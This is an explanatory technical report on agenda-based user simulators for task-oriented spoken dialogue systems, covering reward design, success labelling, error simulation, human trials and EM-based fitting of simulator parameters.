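# Agenda-based simulated users as a source of labelled dialogues for training reward models

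## How dialogue systems learn from reward

An agenda-based simulated user is a program that takes the user's side in a conversation with a dialogue system. It draws a goal at random, such as getting the phone number of a cheap restaurant in the north of a city, keeps a stack of the things it still has to say, and continues until it reaches the goal or gives up. Researchers at the University of Cambridge introduced the method in 2007 to train dialogue systems for which no recorded conversations existed. Because the program stores its goal, it is easy to check whether the dialogue system met it, so every simulated conversation comes with a label of success or failure. Researchers later used these labels to train reward models, which estimate from the conversation alone whether it succeeded. A reward model can then guide the training of a system that talks to people whose goals nobody has recorded.

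### The parts of a spoken dialogue system

The dialogue systems in this report are task-oriented, meaning that they help a user complete a specific task through conversation. In *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI*, Gao, Galley and Li (2018) classed the voice assistants of the time, such as Siri and Alexa, as task-oriented, unlike social chatbots, which people talk to for company.

Much of the Cambridge work uses one small domain, restaurants in Cambridge. *Reward Estimation for Dialogue Policy Optimisation* (Su, Gašić and Young, 2018) describes the database, which holds about 150 venues, each with six attributes, or slots. Users can search by area, price range and food type, and once the system has found a venue, they can ask for its phone number, address and postcode. A user goal in this domain therefore consists of the constraints a restaurant must satisfy and the facts the user wants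 to learn about it.

A spoken request passes through five components. The speech recogniser turns sound into words, or into a list of likely word sequences. The semantic decoder converts the words into a dialogue act, a formal notation for what an utterance means. For example, "I'd like something Chinese" becomes inform(food=Chinese), and "What's their number?" becomes request(phone). The belief tracker updates the belief state, a probability distribution over what the user wants and has said so far. The dialogue policy uses the belief state to select the system's next act, such as request(area), and the generator turns that act into a sentence for a synthesiser to speak. Some later systems replace this chain with a single neural network. Kwan, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Recent Advances and Challenges in Reinforcement Learning Methods*, reported that most commercial systems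 still kept the components separate, which makes them easier to inspect.

The belief tracker is there because recognisers make mistakes. In their review *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Young, Gašić and colleagues (2013) put the word error rate at 15% to 30% in places such as cars and public spaces. Suppose that after a noisy first utterance the tracker gives "north" a probability of 0.5 and "south" 0.3. A system that simply committed to "north" would have to backtrack if the guess proved wrong. With the whole distribution in hand, the policy can ask again, and if "north" turns up once more among the recogniser's guesses, its probability rises. The calculation is Bayes' rule applied once per turn:

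b′(s′) = η · P(o′ | s′, a) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

Here b(s) is the old probability that the dialogue is in state s, a is the system's last act, o′ is the latest output from the recogniser and decoder, and η scales the results so that they sum to one. The sum predicts the dialogue's new state, and the first probability weights each prediction by how well it fits the new evidence. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a decision problem like this one, in which the true state is hidden and the system acts on a probability distribution over possible states.

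### Reward and return

For a long time designers wrote the policy by hand, as a flow chart. Even small choices were hard to settle. A system that has decoded "Chinese" can ask whether that is correct, or it can include the check in its next question, as in "And what price range for Chinese food?" The second way saves a turn, but if "Chinese" is wrong, the user may need several turns to correct it. The better choice depends on the noise, the user and what happens later in the conversation.

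Ordinary supervised learning, which copies correct examples, does not suit the problem of choosing a dialogue system's acts. In *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques*, Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues (2006) point out that annotators can mark a recorded dialogue as a success or a failure but cannot know which system act at each point would have been best in the long run. A program trained on the recordings would learn only what the old system did most often.

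Reinforcement learning asks less of the designer, who has to specify only how good an outcome is. The system tries acts, collects a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its policy so as to raise the return, the sum of all rewards in one dialogue. Many algorithms do this by estimating a quantity Q(s, a): the return to expect from here to the end if the system performs act a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. In Q-learning, one of the simplest, the system revises its estimate after every step:

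Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · (r + γ · max Q(s′, a′))

The new estimate mixes the old one with the sum of the reward r just received and the best value available from the next state s′. The learning rate α shrinks as training goes on. The discount factor γ makes distant rewards count for less, though it hardly matters in dialogue. Su and colleagues set it to 0.99 or 1 because their conversations typically take six or seven turns. The system also acts at random some of the time, often at first and more rarely later, so that it can discover better acts than the one that currently looks best. Belief states vary continuously, so no table could list them all. The later Cambridge systems therefore estimate Q with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that infers the value of an unvisited belief state from similar ones and measures the uncertainty of each estimate.

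The usual reward is plain. The system loses one point per turn and gains 20 at the end if the dialogue succeeded, which gives the return

R = 20 × 1(success) − N

where N is the number of turns and 1(success) equals 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Su, Vandyke and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Real Users*, count one system utterance and one user utterance together as a turn. They define success by what the system did: it must have provided all the information the user asked for, about a venue that satisfies the user's constraints.

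Suppose a user wants the phone number of a cheap restaurant in the north. Over six turns, the system establishes the price range and area, names a matching restaurant and gives its number. The return is 20 − 6 = 14. If the recogniser instead mistakes "north" for "south" and the user misses the error, the system gives the name and number of a cheap restaurant in the south, and the conversation ends just as politely after six turns. The return is then 0 − 6 = −6. The two conversations would look about equally good to someone who saw only the system's side, but their returns differ by 20 because only the first meets the user's goal.

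The two constants also determine how many extra turns a success is worth. If k more turns would bring success with probability p, continuing raises the expected return only when 20p is greater than k. A success that takes 25 turns scores −5, which is worse than a failure that ends after three. The theory doesn't dictate these numbers. Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues used the same 20 and −1 in *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System*, the 2007 publication that introduced the agenda, and called the choice arbitrary. The sparse reward is a bigger problem in practice. The penalty is the same whatever the system says in a turn, so the learner finds out whether it helped the user only from one yes-or-no judgement at the end. A wrong judgement shifts the return by 20 points.

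### One program to talk, another to grade

Training a policy requires a conversation partner and a source for that final judgement, and the two programs are easy to confuse. The simulated user is the partner. In the Cambridge set-up, it exchanges dialogue acts directly with the belief tracker and the policy, without speech or text. An error generator corrupts a chosen share of the user's acts to imitate misrecognition; this share is the semantic error rate. The reward model takes no part in the conversation and estimates the dialogue's success or return from a record of it.

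A policy that trains only against simulated users does not need a reward model, because the program that sets the simulated user's goal can also check whether the dialogue met it. Success measured against a goal known in advance is called objective success (Obj). The same check works for paid subjects who are assigned a task, but not for real users, who bring their own goals. Real users can be asked to rate the dialogue afterwards, but their ratings are often missing or unreliable. In 2015, Su and colleagues therefore used a simulated user to produce thousands of dialogues with objective labels, and trained a neural network on them to grade conversations with people. A flaw in the simulated user can then pass into the reward model, and from there into a policy that has only ever talked to people.

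### Why recorded dialogues were not enough

Between about 1998 and 2002, several groups tried to learn policies directly from recorded conversations, without a simulated user. They estimated the probability that act a in state s leads to state s′ by dividing the number of times it did so in the corpus by the number of times the system performed a in s. With these probabilities and a reward function, a computer can calculate the best policy without further conversations.

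If the recorded system never performed an act in a given state, both counts are zero, and dividing them gives no estimate. For example, if the system always asked outright whether it had understood the food type, the recordings don't show how users respond when the check is part of the next question. More recordings of the same system would not help, and the best policy may well consist of acts that none of them contains. The method also requires developers to decide how to represent the dialogue's state before they annotate the corpus, and they can hardly change it afterwards.

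Corpora were also small. In their 2006 survey, Schatzmann and colleagues put the typical annotated corpus at about a thousand dialogues, while even trivial problems had more than 100,000 combinations of state and act. One research system at the time had on the order of 10⁸⁷ possible states, but that figure overstates the difficulty because it includes many combinations of features that no conversation would reach. A more useful comparison is the 2007 estimate by Schatzmann and colleagues that training a statistical policy typically takes about ten thousand dialogues.

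Developers of a brand-new system did not have even a thousand dialogues, because collecting them required a working system, which they needed dialogues to build. They could have a hidden person play the machine, in what is known as a Wizard-of-Oz experiment, but this is slow, and the recordings may resemble talk between two people more than talk with a computer. They could also let the system learn from the public from the start, but then its first users would have to put up with more or less random behaviour.

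A simulated user is one way around this problem. Developers fit a model of user behaviour to whatever small corpus they have, then train the policy against it for as many dialogues as needed, including ones where the policy makes moves the old system never made. The gap in the data remains, however, because the recordings may not show how users respond to those moves. The simulated user's response is then an extrapolation, and the policy learns from it even if a real person would have responded differently.

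### Simulated users before 2007

Eckert, Levin and Pieraccini proposed the first statistical simulated user for dialogue systems in 1997. They modelled dialogue acts instead of words or sounds to avoid dealing with the variety of human language, and most later researchers did the same. Their bigram model is a single table of probabilities, P(user act | previous system act). It works in any domain, but each user act depends only on the system act just before it. Schatzmann and colleagues give the example of a flight booking in which the simulated user names New York as the departure city and then, one question later, as the destination. Each answer fits its question, but the two make no sense together. Because the model does not connect one answer to the next, over a longer dialogue the simulated user changes its destination, repeats itself and violates its own constraints. It is also of no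 use for labelling, since it has no goal against which to judge the outcome.

In 2000 the same three researchers limited the table to sensible pairs of acts. Their revised model had one probability that the user supplies a slot the system requests, and others that the user volunteers further slots. These probabilities roughly set how cooperative and forthcoming the user is. Each response still depended only on the last system turn, and the contradictions remained.

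In work published between 1999 and 2002, Scheffler and Young gave the simulated user a goal, a table of slots and values that stays fixed for the whole dialogue. They mapped every path a conversation could take as a network with two kinds of choice point. At the first kind, the program chooses at random, using probabilities estimated from data, for example whether the user says something unintelligible. At the second, the choice depends on the goal, for example whether the user asks for a list of films or for the times of one film. This kept the simulated user from contradicting itself, but someone had to draw much of the network by hand for each new domain, ideally with a prototype system already running.

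Pietquin's 2004 model avoided the network by making the probabilities of the 2000 model depend on a goal and a simple memory. A counter records how often the user has given each piece of information, and the chance of hanging up can depend on this count. A priority value determines how readily the user drops a constraint. Pietquin set all the probabilities by hand. Two projects from 2005 relied more on data. Georgila, Henderson and Lemon predicted the next user act from longer dialogue histories or from a weighted sum of about 290 features of the dialogue. Cuayáhuitl and colleagues enlarged a small corpus by using hidden Markov models to generate both sides of the conversation.

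Few of these programs had been tested on real data. In *Quantitative Evaluation of User Simulation Techniques for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2005), Schatzmann, Georgila and Young tested three of them on 697 travel-booking dialogues between people and four different systems. They fitted each simulator to 90% of the dialogues, gave it the system turns from the rest, and compared its responses with what the human users had said. Of the acts the bigram model produced, 18% matched an act in the human response, compared with 38% for the model of 2000 and 40% for Pietquin's. The bigram model reproduced 22% of the human acts, the model of 2000 reproduced 32%, and Pietquin's reproduced 33%. These percentages rank the three models but don't show that any of them is good enough, because there is no agreed score at which a simulator counts as realistic, and two people in the same situation would not always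 answer alike.

The researchers therefore also generated 150 complete dialogues with each simulator. The bigram dialogues ended far too early, because the simulated user was so uncooperative that the system closed the conversation before booking anything. The 2006 survey, by contrast, describes bigram dialogues as very long. Differences in set-up probably explain the discrepancy. In the 2005 test, all three simulators took their cities and dates from a fixed goal, which removed the worst contradictions, and they talked to a dialogue manager built for the purpose. The two better simulators completed flight bookings more often than the human users had, but more slowly, and their dialogues varied too little in length.

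Pietquin's model, the only one of the three whose choice of act depended on the goal, did worse on measures of goal completion than the simpler model from 2000. Schatzmann and colleagues suspected that a fixed goal was too rigid. Human users changed their minds, and many asked for things outside the goal table, such as a window seat. A stable goal makes a simulated conversation coherent and gives it a label, but human users do not always have a stable goal.

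In 2006, a developer with a new system and no recorded dialogues had few user simulators to choose from. Simulators fitted to data needed a corpus, and Scheffler and Young's network needed a prototype. The remaining models were simple enough that a developer could guess their probabilities, but no one had yet trained a policy against such a model and then tested it on human users.

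## How the agenda-based simulator produces and labels a dialogue (2007)

The simulated user that Schatzmann and colleagues introduced in 2007 has so few parameters that a developer can set them all by hand. Like Scheffler and Young's simulator, it has a goal that keeps its behaviour consistent, but it replaces their hand-drawn network of possible conversations with a stack of dialogue acts. The acts on top of the stack determine what the simulated user says next, and the system's replies change the stack according to a few rules.

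### Goal and agenda

At any moment the simulated user is in a state S, which consists of an agenda A and a goal G. The goal has two parts of its own:

S = (A, G) and G = (C, R)

C contains the constraints, such as type=bar and area=central, and R contains the requests, such as a name, an address and a phone number. The request slots start empty, and the program fills them as the system supplies the values, so R also records which questions the system has answered.

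Before each dialogue, the program uses the system's database to generate a random goal. It turns every constraint into an inform act and every request into a request act, and puts the inform acts above the request acts. It puts a bye() act at the bottom of the agenda, so that it says goodbye when no other acts remain. A goal with three constraints and three requests therefore gives an agenda of seven acts.

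The dialogue then proceeds as a repeating cycle:

S → aᵤ → S′ → aₘ → S″

In state S, the simulated user performs the act aᵤ and moves to state S′. The system, or machine, replies with aₘ, and the simulated user moves to state S″, where the cycle starts again. The model uses three probability distributions: P(aᵤ | S) for the choice of act, P(S′ | aᵤ, S) for the state after the user's act, and P(S″ | aₘ, S′) for the state after the system's reply.

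None of the three depends on anything earlier than the current state. The same limitation made the bigram model's output contradictory, but it does little harm here because the agenda still contains whatever the user has not yet said, and the goal contains what the user is looking for and has found out so far.

### How the agenda changes

Because the agenda is in order of priority, the program only has to decide how many acts to take off the top, or pop. If the agenda has N acts and A[N] is the top one, then

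P(aᵤ | S) = δ(aᵤ, A[N−n+1..N]) · P(n | A, G)

where δ equals 1 if its two arguments are identical and 0 otherwise. Once the program has drawn the number n, the user's act follows automatically. A low n produces a user who gives one piece of information at a time, and a high n produces one who volunteers several at once. Schatzmann and colleagues simplify further by drawing n from the same distribution whatever the agenda and goal contain. Any distribution that favours small numbers will do. This replaces a choice among roughly a thousand possible user acts with a choice among a few integers, but it also means that the simulated user is no more forthcoming at the start of a conversation than at the end.

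Updating the state after the simulated user speaks requires no parameters. The simulator removes the popped acts from the agenda, which becomes A′, and leaves the goal unchanged.

The system's reply has more complicated effects, which the model splits into a change of agenda and a change of goal:

P(S″ | aₘ, S′) = P(A″ | aₘ, A′, G″) · P(G″ | aₘ, G′)

The simulator updates the goal first, then updates the agenda based on the new goal. This assumes that the agenda does not affect how the goal changes, and it lets the developer write separate rules for updating each.

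If any agenda could follow any other, the first of these two factors would still be unmanageable. In a follow-up, Schatzmann, Thomson and Young, in *Statistical User Simulation with a Hidden Agenda*, estimated that it would need about 10⁵⁰ parameters. They assumed a thousand possible acts on each side, ten million goals and agendas of up to eight acts. (Their formula for the number of agendas actually gives about 10²⁴, not the 10²⁰ they used, so the total would be even larger.)

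Two assumptions make the problem smaller. The acts already on the agenda stay where they are, and new ones can only go on top. Each item in the system's act also triggers exactly one new user act, or push, which depends only on that item and the goal:

P(A″ | aₘ, A′, G″) = δ(A″[1..N′], A′[1..N′]) · ∏ᵢ P(A″[N′+i] | aₘ[i], G″)

Here N′ is the number of acts left after popping, and the product runs over the items in the system's act. The program pushes exactly one act per item. An item need not add anything to the agenda, because the program can push an empty act, null(), and delete it afterwards.

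The number of parameters falls to about 10¹³. That is still too many to set individually, but a developer can now cover them with general rules, because each entry specifies only how the user should respond to one thing the system has said, given the user's goal. If the system mentions a value that violates a constraint, the program might push negate(), an inform act with the right value, or a deny act that contains both values. If the system asks for a slot, the program can push an inform act with the answer. The developer sets the probability of each option. Because of the product, the user's reaction to one item cannot depend on what else the system said in the same turn.

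After the pushes, the program cleans up the agenda deterministically. It removes empty and duplicate acts, any acts beneath a bye(), and requests for slots that the system has already filled. It keeps a request that it has just pushed, so the simulated user can ask again for something it has already been told.

### How the goal changes

The update of the goal also has two factors, one for the requests and one for the constraints:

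P(G″ | aₘ, G′) = P(R″ | aₘ, R′, C″) · P(C″ | aₘ, R′, C′)

Either the constraints stay the same, the goal gains a new one, or an existing one takes a different value, which may be "dontcare". The probabilities of these outcomes depend on yes-or-no questions about the system's act, such as whether it asks for a particular slot or reports that no venue matches. A developer therefore needs to set only a few numbers, whereas a full model would need one for every combination of goal and system act.

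The model treats the request slots as independent. Each slot either takes a value from the system's act or stays unchanged, depending on its current value, the value offered, and whether the system's information agrees with the constraints. If the system gives a bar's phone number and mentions in the same act that the bar is in the wrong part of town, the phone slot can stay empty.

In the follow-up, Schatzmann and colleagues reduce the goal update to two fixed rules. When the system supplies the value of an empty request slot and nothing else in its act violates a constraint, the program fills the slot. When the system asks about a slot, the program adds a constraint for it. The agenda update separately decides whether the simulated user answers the question.

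The agenda is especially useful early in training, when the policy chooses its acts at random. The agenda-based user can ignore an irrelevant question, pop the next act from its stack and keep pursuing its goal, whereas a simulator that can only react to the system's last act has nothing sensible to react to. Some dialogues therefore succeed by chance, and the policy needs these successes to learn.

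### A dialogue about a bar

The 2007 paper illustrates the method with a user who wants the name, address and phone number of a central bar that serves beer. The table shows the agenda just before each user turn. It groups neighbouring acts of the same type, so "inform: bar, beer" stands for two inform acts.

| User turn | What has just happened | Agenda, from top to bottom | Acts popped |
|---|---|---|---|
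| 1 | The program has drawn the goal and filled the agenda | inform: bar, beer, central; request: name, address, phone; bye | 2 |
| 2 | One new constraint, two acts pushed | negate: beer; inform: cheap, central; request: name, address, phone; bye | 1 |
| 3 | One act pushed | affirm; inform: cheap, central; request: name, address, phone; bye | 3 |
| 4 | Two request slots filled, two requests deleted | request: phone; bye | 1 |
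| 5 | The last request slot filled | bye | 1 |

The system opens with a greeting that requires no reaction. The program draws n = 2 and pops the top two acts, which together form a request for a bar that serves beer. The location stays on the agenda for later.

The system then misinterprets the user as wanting a wine bar and asks about the price range. This act has two items, so the program pushes two acts onto the agenda. The goal has no price yet, so the program adds the constraint pricerange=cheap in response to the question. It pushes an inform act with this answer, and above it negate(drinks=beer), which rejects wine and gives the correct value, beer. The correction is more urgent, and with n = 1 it is the only act the user produces this turn. The answer about price stays on the agenda for another turn. A bigram model would have omitted that answer, because it responds only to the system's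 last act, which by then is no longer the question about price.

Next the system checks whether the user wants a bar serving beer. The program pushes affirm() and draws n = 3, so the simulated user confirms, gives the price range and mentions the town centre. The system recommends Murphy's on Main Square, which serves cheap beer. This reply fills the name and address slots, and the clean-up deletes the two matching requests before the simulated user makes them. The simulated user asks for the phone number, receives it and says goodbye.

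### Computing the label

A program labels the dialogue by comparing what the system did with the user's final goal. It looks up the recommended venue in the database and checks it against every constraint, then checks whether the system has answered every request. Murphy's is a cheap, central bar that serves beer, and all three request slots have values. The dialogue is a success after five turns, so the return is 20 − 5 = 15.

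Suppose instead that the system recommends a beer bar in the centre and tells the user that it is expensive. The price violates a constraint, so the program can push a correction onto the agenda. If the system then finds the right bar and the dialogue takes one extra turn, the return is 20 − 6 = 14.

If the system gives only the bar's name and address, nothing in its act contradicts the goal. The program fills both slots, the simulated user asks for the phone number, and the conversation ends with a goodbye after five turns. The database entry shows that the bar is expensive, so the dialogue is a failure and the return is 0 − 5 = −5. In this example, the error lowers the return by one point if the system reveals it and by 20 points if it doesn't.

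Labelling this dialogue by the original goal would wrongly count it as a success, because that goal contained no price and the expensive bar would satisfy all its constraints. The problem became more important as the simulator grew. *Parameter estimation for agenda-based user simulation*, by Keizer, Gašić and colleagues, describes a version from around 2010 that has 23 random decisions, governed by 27 parameters. One of these decisions is whether the simulated user changes its goal even though the system has just offered a matching venue. If the label came from the original goal, a system would lose 20 points for following the change.

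The later Cambridge work therefore judges a dialogue against the user's final goal. In *Sample efficient deep reinforcement learning for dialogue systems with large action spaces* (Weisz, Budzianowski and colleagues, 2018), a dialogue succeeds if the offered venue matches that goal and the system has provided all the further information the user asked for. A dialogue that meets only part of the goal gets no credit. A dialogue also fails if the user has not reached the goal within 25 turns.

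The label is exact in that it follows from the goal and the database without anyone's judgement, but we can't tell from it whether the simulated user or the system caused a failure. If request(phone) and bye() are left on the agenda, the formula for popping allows n = 2, so the simulated user can ask for the phone number and leave before the system can give it. The phone slot then stays empty, and the system loses 20 points even though it did nothing wrong. A developer can add a rule against this case, but every oddity in the simulated user's behaviour affects which dialogues succeed.

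Some goals may also have no solution, because a constraint added halfway through, like the price range above, could rule out every venue in the database. The simulated user in *Training and Evaluation of the HIS POMDP Dialogue System in Noise* (Gašić, Keizer and colleagues, 2008) varies in patience and relaxes its constraints when the system cannot satisfy them, so that the policy can learn to negotiate.

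### Adding recognition errors

A policy trained on the user's acts exactly as the program produces them would learn to rely on error-free input, which a speech recogniser does not provide. The error generator, or error model, therefore alters a copy of each user act before passing it to the belief tracker.

An error model produces misunderstandings like the one in the bar dialogue. The simulated user's act contains drinks=beer, the error model changes the value to wine, and the system responds to the changed act. The user's goal and the program's record of the original act still contain beer.

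The error model does not make the label wrong, because the label depends only on the goal, the database and the system's acts, none of which pass through the error model. Even if half of the user's acts reach the system corrupted, the label is still correct, though more noise means that more dialogues are labelled as failures. In a recorded conversation with a member of the public, by contrast, the recogniser's output is often the only evidence of what the person wanted, so a recognition error can also make the label wrong.

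The simplest error model picks a wrong value at random. In the first Cambridge experiments, described in *Training a real-world POMDP-based Dialogue System*, Thomson, Schatzmann and colleagues trained the policy without errors at first, then continued training while randomly changing each concept word with a probability of 0.05. If these errors are independent, the chance that an act with two concepts contains at least one error is 1 − 0.95², or about 10%.

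For this reason, error rates in this literature are not always comparable. Weisz and colleagues use "semantic error rate" for the probability that the system receives a single concept (a slot, a value or the type of act) incorrectly. At a rate of 15%, an act with three concepts would contain at least one error about 39% of the time.

Real recognisers confuse some words far more often than others. Gašić and colleagues imitated this with confusion matrices, which record how often one item is mistaken for another. They estimated these matrices from labelled dialogues. Their simulator could also pass on several guesses about the same act, much as a recogniser does.

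Policies trained with gradually increasing noise succeeded more often at high error rates than policies trained without any, but only when the simulator supplied its two best guesses. With just the best guess, they performed about the same. The researchers began training without noise, waited for performance to level off and then raised the error rate in stages. The whole process took about 100,000 simulated dialogues.

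Developers can also introduce errors earlier in the chain. *Investigation of Error Simulation Techniques for Learning Dialog Policies* (2019) reviews methods that alter the audio, the sequence of phonemes, the text or the dialogue act. Altering the act is convenient because the simulated user needs no words or voice, but developers have to make the errors resemble those of the recogniser and decoder. When 36 people talked to the system in a 2008 trial by Gašić and colleagues, the semantic error rate was 25.2%. It fell to 4.1% when the researchers gave the decoder accurate transcripts, so the recogniser caused about 84% of the errors.

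PyDial, a later Cambridge toolkit for building dialogue systems, divides the work in the same way. According to its documentation, CUED Dialogue Systems Group's *Simulation*, one component produces the user's act and a separate error simulator turns it into a list of possible meanings. The noise affects only what the system receives, so the simulated user always understands the system perfectly, whereas a person may mishear a synthetic voice.

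### The first test with people

Schatzmann and colleagues set the simulator's probabilities by hand and used the simulator to train a policy for the Hidden Information State system, one of the first POMDP dialogue systems large enough for a realistic task. The system gave information about hotels, bars and restaurants in a fictitious town. According to Thomson and colleagues, the town had about 40 venues, and the system chose among them using eight attributes, including price range, area, food and music.

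To make learning manageable, the system reduced the belief state to five features, such as the probabilities of the two most likely hypotheses and the number of matching venues. It stored representative points in this smaller space and recorded the average return that followed each act at each point. After every 1,000 dialogues, it updated the policy to favor the acts with the highest averages.

The policy started from random behaviour and trained on about 60,000 simulated dialogues, with no simulated errors. Its average return levelled off after roughly 25,000 dialogues at about 14 points, the score of a system that succeeds every time in six turns. Collecting those 25,000 dialogues from people would have required more than 6,000 volunteers at four conversations each. Later training added a 5% chance of error per concept word.

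The researchers then tested the policy on 40 people, some of them non-native speakers of English. Each person received four tasks, such as finding the address of a cheap Chinese restaurant in the west of the town. The town was fictitious so that nobody could already know the answer. Of the 160 dialogues, 145 (90.6%) ended with a correct recommendation. Dialogues took an average of 5.59 turns to complete, counting the full length of those in which the system never offered a correct venue.

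Recognition was poor, with a word error rate of 29.8%. In the follow-up, Schatzmann and colleagues report that only 84 of the 160 dialogues had a semantic accuracy above 90%. The policy therefore handled more noise than it was trained on, though the belief tracker probably helped. Each task had exactly one solution among about 40 venues, so the system could hardly have completed 90% of the tasks by guessing.

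The trial provided the evidence missing in 2006 that a policy trained on a simulated user with hand-set probabilities worked for people. It doesn't show how much the agenda contributed, because the researchers tested no other policy or simulator. The sample was also small. With 160 dialogues, the 95% margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points, and probably more because each person contributed four dialogues.

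The measure of success was also lenient. The system had to recommend a venue that matched all the constraints in the task, but it did not have to answer the user's other questions. In one published dialogue, a person asks for a five-star hotel in the east of the town, near the park. The recogniser transcribes "East side of town" as "use side of town", and the system asks for the area again. In the fourth turn it recommends the Royal Hotel, which completes the task by the trial's criterion. The person then asks for the phone number, but the system replies that the hotel has five stars and is near the park. It gives the number in the sixth turn, after the person repeats the question.

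If the person had hung up in frustration after the fifth turn, the trial would still have counted as a success, but it would have been a failure under Weisz and colleagues' stricter label. The 90.6% is therefore an upper limit on the share of dialogues that would have passed the stricter test. Schatzmann and colleagues warned that the policy was not necessarily optimal, and planned to use the 160 recordings to estimate the probabilities they had set by hand.

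## Fitting the simulator to recorded dialogues and testing it against people (2007–2010)

Schatzmann and colleagues hoped that estimating the probabilities from the 160 recordings would spare developers from setting them by hand. They also wanted the policy to suit how people behave, which may differ from what the simulator's designer imagines.

### Why counting is not enough

Fitting a bigram model means counting how often each user act follows each system act. The agenda model is harder to fit because its parameters give the probability that the user pushes a certain act onto the agenda, while a transcript shows only the acts the user eventually says.

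Suppose the system asks "What price range?" and the user says "Cheap, please." The transcript doesn't show whether the question made the user push this answer onto the agenda or the answer was already on top, in which case the user would have said it next whatever the system asked.

Earlier projects avoided the problem by annotating each turn with the state of the dialogue and predicting the user's act from that. Manual annotation is expensive, though, and annotators disagree, while a tool that annotates automatically takes a long time to build. Schatzmann and colleagues wanted to use recordings labelled only with dialogue acts, so they treated the goal and the agenda as hidden variables. For a recording D and one possible sequence X of goals and agendas, the model gives the joint probability

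P(X, D) = ∏ₜ P(nₜ | Aₜ, Gₜ) · P(A″ₜ | aₘ,ₜ, A′ₜ, G″ₜ) · P(G″ₜ | aₘ,ₜ, G′ₜ)

The product runs over the turns t. Its factors are the probabilities of the number of acts popped, the change of agenda and the change of goal. The best parameters θ are those that make the recordings most probable, which means maximising

L(θ) = log Σ_X P(X, D | θ)

Finding the best θ is hard because the sum covers every possible sequence of hidden states, and there are at least 10²⁰ possible agendas at each step. The sum is also inside the logarithm, so no simple formula gives the answer.

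### Expectation-maximisation with a hidden agenda

Expectation-maximisation deals with the second obstacle by alternating between two steps. The expectation step uses the current parameters to calculate how probable each hidden sequence is, given the recording. The maximisation step then re-estimates the parameters by counting events as if they were visible, weighting each one by the probability of its sequence. The next expectation step uses the new parameters. No round can make the recordings less probable, but the process may settle on a local optimum instead of the best solution overall.

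To make the calculation feasible, Schatzmann and colleagues first reduced the roughly 10¹³ push probabilities to 400. They grouped all combinations of system item and user goal into 20 summary conditions, such as "the system confirms a value that agrees with the goal" or "the system requests a slot", and the possible reactions into 20 summary pushes, such as "give the requested value". A version published in 2009 had roughly 30 of each, or about 900 probabilities.

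The categories do not mention particular slots or values, so their number stays the same when the database grows. The drawback is that the simulated user reacts to a question about food in the same way as to a question about price.

Two further simplifications left only the push probabilities to estimate. The researchers estimated the distribution of n, the number of items in a user act, by counting the items in each recorded act; n ranges from 0 to about 6. The 2009 version made this distribution depend on the type of act on top of the agenda. The goal changed according to fixed rules, so a program could work out the changes from the recorded acts, and only the agenda remained hidden.

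As the program works through each recorded dialogue, it builds a tree of the user's possible agendas. Nobody knows in what order the user meant to mention things, so the program starts with every order of the constraints and every order of the requests. A goal with three of each gives 3! × 3! = 36 starting agendas. Each system act adds branches for all the pushes it could have triggered. Each user act then removes the agendas whose top acts don't match what the person said. The program also merges identical agendas and can discard very improbable ones. In one sample dialogue, the tree grew to several hundred agendas before shrinking to a single empty one at the end.

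Schatzmann and colleagues illustrate the branching with a system act that confirms one value and requests another slot, such as "Chinese food. What price range?" The simulated user reacts to the confirmation with a plain "yes" (probability 0.3), a "yes" that repeats the value (0.4) or nothing (0.3). It reacts to the question by pushing the requested price (0.5), one of two other constraints (0.2 each) or nothing (0.1). Three possible reactions to the confirmation and four to the question make twelve branches for every existing agenda.

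Suppose the recorded reply is "Yes, something cheap", and two agendas were equally probable beforehand, one with the price on top and one with the area on top. If the user pushed "yes" and the price, the reply fits both agendas, and the probability is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. If the user pushed only "yes", the reply fits only the agenda that already had the price on top, and the probability is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.015. The first explanation therefore receives 0.15 / 0.165, or about 0.91, of the weight, and the program counts this turn as 0.91 of a case in which the question triggered the answer and 0.09 of a case in which it triggered nothing.

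Adding up such fractions over all the recordings gives the new estimate:

P(push | condition) = expected number of times the condition triggered this push / expected number of times the condition arose

Later turns can shift the weights, since an act that the person says in the sixth turn may have been waiting on the agenda since the second. The forward/backward algorithm takes this into account. For each agenda i at step k it calculates a forward probability αᵢ(k), which covers everything observed up to that point, and a backward probability βᵢ(k), which covers everything observed afterwards. The weight of a transition from agenda i to agenda j is then

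τₖ(i, j) = αᵢ(k) · aᵢⱼ · βⱼ(k+1) / α_end(K)

where aᵢⱼ is the current probability of the transition and α_end(K) is the probability of the whole recording. In practice the estimates settled after a few rounds.

### What the designers still wrote by hand

A designer still has to define the summary conditions and pushes and write the rules that translate them into real dialogue acts. The Cambridge group recommended starting with one category for each type of act, which gave about 15 conditions and 15 pushes, and then splitting any category that covered different situations. For example, a user should react differently to a confirmation that agrees with the user's goal and one that contradicts it. These refinements took about a day, and designers can reuse the result in other domains that use the same dialogue acts.

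A more serious limitation is that the fixed rules for the goal let the simulated user add a constraint but never drop or change one. A person who learns that the town has no cheap Chinese restaurant may settle for an expensive one or for Italian food, but the fitted simulator keeps asking for a cheap Chinese one. It could have learned little about compromise from the recordings anyway, because every task in the trial had exactly one solution, so people had little reason to give up a constraint.

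As a first check, Schatzmann and colleagues ran the same dialogue manager with the fitted simulator and with the original, hand-set one. They compared the results with the 84 recorded dialogues that had semantic accuracy above 90%, since the simulators were not meant to imitate recognition errors.

| | People | Fitted simulator | Hand-set simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogues | 84 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
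| Average length in turns | 3.30 | 3.38 | 4.04 |
| Correct venue recommended | 98% | 94% | 93% |
| Average return | 16.23 | 15.32 | 14.65 |

The differences between the fitted simulator and people were not statistically significant. Fitting mainly corrected the length of the dialogues and hardly changed the success rate. The test was easy to pass, however, because the 84 dialogues came from the same corpus the researchers had used for fitting, and because two simulators can produce the same averages while behaving differently turn by turn. Schatzmann and colleagues left open whether a policy trained on the fitted simulator would work better for people.

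### Testing a policy on another simulator

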